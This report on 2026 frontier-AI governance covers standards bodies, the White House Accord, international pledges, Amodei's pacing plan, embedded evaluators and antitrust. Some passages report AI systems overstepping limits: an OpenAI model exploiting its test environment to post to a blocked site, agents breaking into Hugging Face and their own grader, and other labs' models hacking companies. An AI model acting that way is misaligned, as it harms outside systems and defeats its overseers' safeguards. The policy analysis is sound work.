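The call for a separate standards body followed an improvised government intervention. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He had spent months discussing an alternative with the administration, rival lab leaders and European officials, and he published it on 14 July.

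### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the US set up a federally overseen standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. AI companies would provide most of the funding, because the body would need expert staff and a great deal of computing power. He told Axios that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

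The body would first decide which models its rules covered. A model would count as frontier if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks, whichever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Unlike a threshold based on computing operations, this test would cover a small model with dangerous abilities. But no one knows whether a model qualifies until someone runs the benchmarks, so a developer could avoid the rules by testing its model badly or not at all.

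At first, frontier labs would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, attempts to get around safety controls, and signs of deception. The labs would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret from the labs so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. Once the tests proved reliable, developers could deploy a frontier model in the US only if it passed. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

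A review before release comes too late if a model causes trouble inside the company first. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions about where to post its results. One instruction named GitHub, a public code-sharing site that the model's test environment blocked. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in that environment, then posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI paused its use of the model and developed new safeguards.

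Hassabis's plan drew unusual praise from his rivals. Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. They agreed more on the need for outside tests than on who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts the plan with Amodei's, in which a federal agency like the aviation regulator could block releases from its first day. Altman wanted a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and offer those that complied access to frontier models and markets.

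Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start. But he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis had written only that formal requirements "could quickly follow". He gave no date, and no test for when the body would be ready.

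FINRA is a disputed model. Its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has said that its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find occasional fines cheaper than compliance. An AI body with a few paying members would depend on each of them far more than FINRA depends on any one broker.

### How the plan lost its government overseer

For a few weeks the federal version looked likely. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. is about to design an AI regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission would have supervised the new body, as it does FINRA.

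In early August the administration also agreed with leading AI companies on a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, which made smaller labs unhappy, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A developer that wasn't at the meeting can't prepare for a review without seeing the terms.

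The public-private body then stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support within the administration for the draft executive order, whereas 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since officials would find it harder to back an order that two such powerful executives opposed. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. For the time being, the labs could therefore either create a body without an overseer or go without one.

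OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

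By early December, none of the three companies had announced SAFA's launch. In September, the working group was discussing candidates to lead SAFA, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the independent evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which would make it awkward for him to advise on standards for OpenAI's models.

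### What would SAFA do?

SAFA would support outside tests, set rules for incident reports, accredit auditors and work out what the labs' existing voluntary promises require in practice. The last task could be the most useful. For example, two labs can both promise to protect their model weights when one means against ordinary criminals and the other means against state hackers. A standard could specify which attackers a lab must protect against and what evidence an auditor should see, so that the auditor could tell whether the lab had fallen short. But a lab could still withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, unless SAFA's members agreed to keep to the standard anyway.

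Common rules for reporting incidents would help settle disputes like the one over whether the Claude break-ins were alignment failures. If every lab in SAFA had to report what the model was told to do, what it did and how long staff took to notice, outsiders could judge for themselves, though they would still know little about labs that stayed out.

The planners have not settled which developers SAFA would cover, and the September reports left its membership rules open. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside at first, but SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine coverage, so its founders could influence which of their competitors came under its rules. The independent board majority that Hassabis proposed would reduce that problem.

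Whether SAFA should run tests itself is also unsettled. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already runs some. Industry insiders doubt that CAISI has enough money or technical expertise, according to ETV Bharat, and some members of the working group want SAFA to supplement CAISI's tests with its own. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

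If both organisations test models, they need to agree on what happens when their results conflict. Otherwise a lab could advertise the test it passed and play down the one it failed. Hassabis's essay suggests one way to divide the testing, since he wanted federal agencies and the national laboratories to help with national security tests. Those tests may require secret information about weapons, which a private body would struggle to obtain. SAFA could then concentrate on tests for deception and other signs of misalignment, where the labs' own researchers have the most experience.

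OpenAI also backs the Appia Foundation, which aims to turn international standards into criteria that an outside assessor can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the foundation's purpose as producing evidence that people can reuse when different organisations supply the model, the infrastructure and the application. Such evidence could help a bank that runs one company's model in another company's data centre, but it would be less useful for deciding whether a new frontier model is too dangerous to release.

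### Why some companies object to common standards

Zuckerberg wants each company to answer for its own products and doesn't want any single body, public or private, to govern AI. This has some merit, because a mistake in a common standard would affect every lab that followed it, while labs with different methods might catch one another's errors. But a minimum standard need not stop a lab from doing more. His approach also depends on each company caring enough about harm to outsiders, a weakness that Responsible Care's record on pollution exposed in the chemical industry.

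Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Huang has questioned the need for new AI regulation and said in September that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". That is true of some safety work, since customers also want reliable products. But OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before, and the trade-off it described in that model shows that innovation and safety can conflict. Huang's company, Nvidia, also has an interest in the matter, because it sells chips for training AI models and a standard strict enough to delay training could reduce its sales.

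Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the dominant labs of forming a cartel, seems to object more to who writes the standards than to having them. In November Cohere signed the Paris Call, an international declaration whose signatories promise to follow common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it too.

Hassabis had already partly addressed Gomez's complaint in his essay by proposing that open-source developers get a place on the board and that anyone below the frontier be exempt. These protections would matter only if SAFA adopted them, and 李 reports that some people in the industry still fear open-source developers will have little part in drafting its standards.

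A person who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work was sceptical for another reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation in response to public worry without solving the underlying problem. SAFA would improve on the Forum mainly by checking whether labs follow common guidance, but its planners have not yet given it the power to do so.

### The White House Accord

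Five days after the press reported the plan for SAFA, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hindustan Times lists Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir among those who attended but did not sign. The accord therefore lacks Microsoft and Amazon, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but it includes xAI and Nvidia.

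The accord commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that staff fix any faults.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently.
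4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Suppose a model in training gets onto the internet and enters another company's network. The first layer should stop it or raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why, the auditor should check whether the fix works, and the board committee should hear from both. The accord does not require the company to publish the audit or tell the government, though a state law such as California's might require it to report the incident.

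These controls apply during training, a stage that Hassabis's pre-release review would miss. But Hassabis wanted a common set of tests, and the accord specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two labs could therefore both pass their audits even if their auditors measured different things. The standards that the signatories promised to develop at their regular meetings could eventually close this gap. The signatories also acknowledged that turning the controls into law might make sense.

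The internal team's authority matters a great deal. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company could have a competent safety team, as the second layer requires, and still have the same accident if executives could overrule the team.

The accord is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to SAFA's design because each company remains responsible for itself and picks its own auditor. Zuckerberg called the accord a start and wrote, in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that the audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the labs' technology. Trump was less sure about outside scrutiny, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for anyone to come in and examine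 such complex models. The accord's third layer requires an auditor to do this.

Trump also said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to punish a company for breaking a public promise. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, responded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks, because the American people suffer the consequences of the labs' unsafe decisions.

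### What the signatories have done since September

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the US ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), so it is not primarily a safety regulator. Its members met representatives of the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then announced the accord's first deadlines.

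By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The promise about the fourth layer is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the companies as saying they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance, also by 31 January.

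These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised than the original text did. But their order is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has settled the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to check. The signatories also stressed the need for common auditing standards but set no date for them, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. SAFA's planners want it to accredit auditors, but if it launches in 2027, the first auditors will already be at work.

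The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Neither xAI nor Nvidia was among the Forum's six members in May 2026, so the Forum would have to admit them or find another way to include them. The choice of the Forum suggests that SAFA was not yet ready to take on the work.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two international statements followed the accord. Six governments and ten companies backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The ten Dumfries House Principles came out on 4 December, after about two months of confidential talks.

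| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Ten, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others |
| **Governments** | US | Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain | No government signatories reported |
| **Main duties** | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audit, board oversight | Some independent testing, disclosure of risks, early warnings, shutdown of failing systems | General principles, including caution at the frontier and human accountability |
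| **Enforcement** | No penalties | Unclear | None; not meant as regulation |

The Paris Call has the most demanding terms of the three. Its signatories agree to disclose their frontier models' capabilities and risks, which the White House Accord does not require, and to shut systems down when things go wrong. But Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the promises can be without them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord, so they have made broader promises than Google and Meta, two of their largest competitors.

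The Dumfries House Principles are much less specific. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that describes the companies as signatories, while Khaleej Times says only that they helped develop the text. The difference matters little in practice because the principles contain few duties that a company could clearly breach. The closest they come is a statement, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". If a bank's AI agent emptied a customer's account, the bank and the model's developer could both accept that principle and still disagree about who should pay.

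John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to put the principles into practice by establishing who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and making sure people can intervene when it fails. George Osborne of OpenAI, quoted in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), said that developers had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress"; under the principles, each company decides that pace for itself.

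## Can rival labs slow down together, and who would check?

A lab has little reason to slow down while its rivals keep going. In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies made this point in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading labs believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need.

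The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and this helped it attract people who disagree with one another. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The signatures show wide support inside the labs for being able to slow down, but much less agreement on when to do it.

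### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slower pace now. Under his proposal, labs would still train models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

His first reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors. Anthropic had given similar warnings before, and some researchers were unimpressed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said the big labs were jumping on a "hype train". Noah Giansiracusa said the growing share of code written by AI showed that the technology was helpful, but he saw no cause for concern.

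METR, a non-profit evaluator, provided stronger evidence in November. It studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, with AI itself probably responsible for most of the increase. This is a better answer to Giansiracusa than a count of AI-written code, because METR looked at how quickly the models improved. But the range is wide, and progress at 1.3 times the earlier rate leaves far more time to react than progress at three times that rate.

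Amodei's second reason is that a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. The agents worked together towards a shared goal and also tried to break into the system that was grading them.

The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. He also doesn't think the problem is limited to OpenAI. Meta reported in August that one of its models hacked another company during a security test, and Google disclosed similar break-ins on 18 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

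A slowdown is useful only if labs can do something with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers couldn't have learned much about those faults from them. Current models do show such faults. He believes an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it for alignment.

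Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has promised to do whatever its rivals do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, and chatbot subscribers have sued four companies over the supposed slowdown. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

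### How the other labs replied

Altman gave the most substantial answer. The Indian Express quoted him as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also said that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India. That committed OpenAI to inspection, but not to any particular limit on its speed. Musk wrote only "Dario is right" and made no commitment for xAI.

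Hassabis voiced support too, but he no longer ran Google DeepMind and could not promise anything on its behalf. Google did not endorse a slowdown. Outlook India describes the company as building stronger safety controls while continuing to push capabilities. After a week of headlines about an industry-wide slowdown, two companies had agreed to let inspectors in, but there was still no agreement between companies to slow down.

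### The proposals of November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, outlining a law for frontier companies based on five principles. He also described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The table draws on accounts by Mathur and Diario TI (*Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Assessments before training and internal use as well as release; reports of serious incidents | Assesses whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training |
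| **Tests and audits** | Tests by government or licensed outsiders; power for regulators to block training, internal use or release | Works with METR and the British and American government institutes |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Hosts six METR employees |
| **Limit on self-improvement** | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop the next one | Is trying out a 14-day wait |
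| **Capability thresholds** | No training or deployment past a threshold without matching improvements in safety | Has delayed its next model, but has announced no thresholds under this plan |

Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. The most expensive is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. Smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards still fall short in January. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security faults. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

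If, as METR estimates, Anthropic now makes in six months the progress that used to take a year, it would have to add another six months to return to its old pace, which is more than four times the six weeks.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

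The two companies differ over who should set the limits. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI's proposal relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives the government no specific role. Companies could adopt OpenAI's proposal sooner, but it would bind only those that joined.

### What can an embedded evaluator see?

Both versions work only if someone can tell whether a lab has kept to its limit. The labs' own disclosures are unreliable. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google didn't disclose this until September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. An evaluator inside the company with the right to publish might have reported it months earlier.

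Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

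METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to redact details in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted details. Less trusted evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

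METR also works with OpenAI, Google and Meta, so it could leak secrets from one lab to another. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that, to prevent this, the six evaluators work under binding agreements and don't share what they learn, even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions matter for a joint slowdown because they could let one organisation inspect several labs and tell each whether its rivals were keeping to a limit, without revealing how those rivals build their models.

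Payment is a less obvious problem. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the labs, though they give it free use of their models, which it needs for some of its research. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models, and Accenture has a much larger stake. Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models should be financially independent of the company they assess. But Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

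OpenAI has been slower to act. By mid-October it had presented no plan for embedded evaluators, though Mowshowitz later reported that it had agreed to have them in some form. Reuters found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about what evaluators could not see.

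Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but METR is in a weaker position than those examiners. An examiner's agency can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish. Anthropic also chose METR and is not legally required to keep it on.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If they could read a random tenth of the documents a lab produces, they would have a 10% chance of finding a fault that appears in one document and a 65% chance of finding one that appears in ten. Evaluators are therefore more likely to notice that a lab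 routinely ignores a speed limit than that it broke one once. They could improve these odds by asking staff where to look, which is one reason private interviews matter.

Rivals may also be unable to check an evaluator's findings, as METR's November report on Anthropic shows. Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and METR reached a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic hid much of the evidence. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other labs how to go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means rivals would have to take an evaluator's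 word on how fast a lab is progressing, which is what a pacing agreement tries to control.

### What should a speed limit measure?

Labs could agree to limit how much computing power they use for training, how often they release models, how they use new models in their own research, or how capable their models become. Each limit needs a different kind of check.

| Limit | How to check it | How a lab could get round it |
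|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Count chips, running time and electricity | Train more efficiently |
| **Time between releases** | Look at release dates | Use stronger models internally |
| **Use of new models for AI research** | Inspect internal records of what the model does | Describe capability research as safety work |
| **Capability thresholds** | Run common tests | Test badly, or add skills the tests miss |

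Compute is probably the easiest limit to verify from outside, since large data centres are hard to hide. But compute becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. If labs became three times as efficient each year, the same compute limit would allow nine times as much effective training after two years. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says these gains appear to be a very large part of the current acceleration. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps.

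Anyone can check release dates, but they don't show how a lab uses a model internally before release. Amodei's waiting period would apply to that stage, giving people time to study a new model before it starts to shape the next one.

The waiting period would slow research less than its length suggests, because the lab could still use its previous model. If a new model makes research 50% faster than the old one did, a 90-day wait would leave the lab only 30 days behind where it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's 14-day version would set it back less than five days. The exemption for safety work is sensible, but an evaluator would have to judge which work qualifies. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better research assistant.

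The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a different rule, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The lab with the top-ranked model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. A lab in second place could then use the leader's model to build a better one, so the frontier would keep advancing, though Howard, who doesn't himself want to slow self-improvement, argued that it would by definition stand still. His rule would spread power more evenly but do little to slow the industry.

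OpenAI's candidate for a common measure of capability is perplexity, which its chief scientist put forward a week before Altman and Brockman's proposal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also published some of OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

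(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. At a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Models that predict better tend to gain new abilities, including some that nobody trained for, so a limit on perplexity might catch dangers that a test for known skills would miss.

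Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself listed several problems. Labs train and test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. A lab could make a model look weaker than it is by not training it on the kind of text used in the test. Perplexity also doesn't measure the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models far more capable. A lab could therefore stop just short of the limit and then train its model to reason for longer.

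Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, because some text is impossible to predict. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Suppose a model's loss falls from 1.50 to 1.45. If the lowest possible loss is 1.40, the model has removed half of its avoidable error, which could be a huge advance. If the lowest possible loss is 1.00, it has removed only a tenth. A fixed limit on perplexity would therefore be hard to set correctly, and perplexity would work better alongside tests of specific skills than in place of them.

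In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an earlier scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only once they had analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Developers could do this voluntarily, under a formal agreement, through a shared auditor, or because the law required it.

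This scheme makes it easier for a lab to be honest, because a lab that admits to a dangerous discovery doesn't fall behind. By contrast, when OpenAI paused training on its most capable models in September 2026, none of its rivals had to follow. But a lab about to overtake the others would have a reason not to look hard for dangers, since a failed test would keep it from taking the lead. A shared auditor would reduce that temptation, because labs would no longer choose their own tests.

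### Rivals outside the deal, including China

Amodei concedes that one careless company could endanger the public even if most others followed the rules. Two labs that slowed down together could use METR to check on each other, but they would still fall behind a third that hadn't signed anything, and the race game suggests that they would eventually abandon the slowdown. Neither Google nor xAI has promised to slow down. The risk from companies that don't join is Amodei's main reason for wanting a law, and it is a strong one as far as American companies are concerned.

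Including China is harder, because American laws and evaluators have no authority over its labs. Amodei estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese labs didn't slow down too, his six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, and the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk would use up all of it. Most of the benefit he hopes for therefore depends on a longer lead or an agreement with China.

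He proposes that the US tighten controls on advanced chips, protect models from theft and stop unauthorised distillation. He argues that a wider US lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. But he fears that a group of AI agents could cause a catastrophe within six to 12 months, long before that strategy could succeed, so he also suggests narrower agreements for now, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and tests of powerful models before release. A mutual speed limit on AI self-improvement could follow. Each side would find that limit hard to verify, because it covers what labs do internally and neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators in.

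Mowshowitz thinks that Amodei underestimates the American lead and that the worry about China is manageable. If frontier American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might also slow down to the extent that they rely on copying them.

### Is the plan self-serving, or too weak?

Anthropic had already submitted draft papers for a stock offering when Amodei published his September essay. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise it, and a slowdown would benefit a company that is ahead, but Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed the essay to help the offering. The November delay did not visibly hurt the company with investors either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though the rise may have had other causes.

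His motives matter less than whether the measures set Anthropic back and whether outsiders can check them. The delay probably does set Anthropic back, because its rivals are so close behind. The 14-day wait has a much smaller effect. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI argues that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight regardless of what its chief executive writes, which is a more specific charge than bad timing.

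Mowshowitz complains that the plan asks for too little. He supports every principle he discusses but wants to know what would give them "teeth". The major labs already test their models and let outsiders test them, so a law that only required tests would change little unless someone could fail a model and enforce that result. Amodei does propose that regulators could block a model, but he has not said how high the thresholds should be, and whether the plan would ever stop a model depends on them.

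Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and finds no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise when to stop. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has kept its promise.

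Some of the labs' employees are alarmed by the pace too. In a personal comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, was still shocked by the recent pace. All three wrote before Amodei published his plan, so their comments support coordination in general rather than his particular measures.

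## When does safety cooperation break competition law?

American courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors, so rival labs that agree to slow down take a legal risk even if they mean well. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield began the discussion of this problem with *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021). They examined, mainly under European law, forms of cooperation that safety researchers were proposing, and looked for versions that competition authorities could accept. Felstead considered the question under American law in November 2025, and thinks most joint safety work would probably survive a court challenge but an agreement to pause development might not.

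### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any contract, since a promise to sell a house to one buyer stops the owner from selling it to another. Courts therefore apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and a plaintiff has to prove both that an agreement existed and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

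The agreement need not be written, and judges can infer one from companies' conduct. But companies that watch each other and independently make the same choice have not agreed to anything. If OpenAI postponed a model because it had read about Anthropic's delay, OpenAI would be acting lawfully. If Altman had first called Amodei to make sure Anthropic would stick to the delay, a court could find an agreement.

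One promise in OpenAI's charter falls on both sides of this line. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. The plaintiff only has to prove that the companies agreed, and the companies can't defend themselves by showing that the agreement did some good. If two labs agreed on a minimum price for their best-aligned models so that they could pay for safety research, they would probably be guilty of price-fixing.

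Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", usually in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for example through higher prices or slower innovation. The companies must then show that it also helped competition. If they can, the plaintiff may still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Suppose two labs tell each other their launch dates while building a joint testing centre. They could probably justify the centre but not the exchange of dates, because the centre would work without that exchange.

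A restriction that would be illegal by itself can also qualify for this more lenient treatment if a legitimate joint project needs it. Lawyers call a restriction without such a project "naked". Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* applies the distinction to chemical companies, which might sometimes need to agree on purchasing terms as part of a real joint venture but are not allowed to simply agree on what they will pay.

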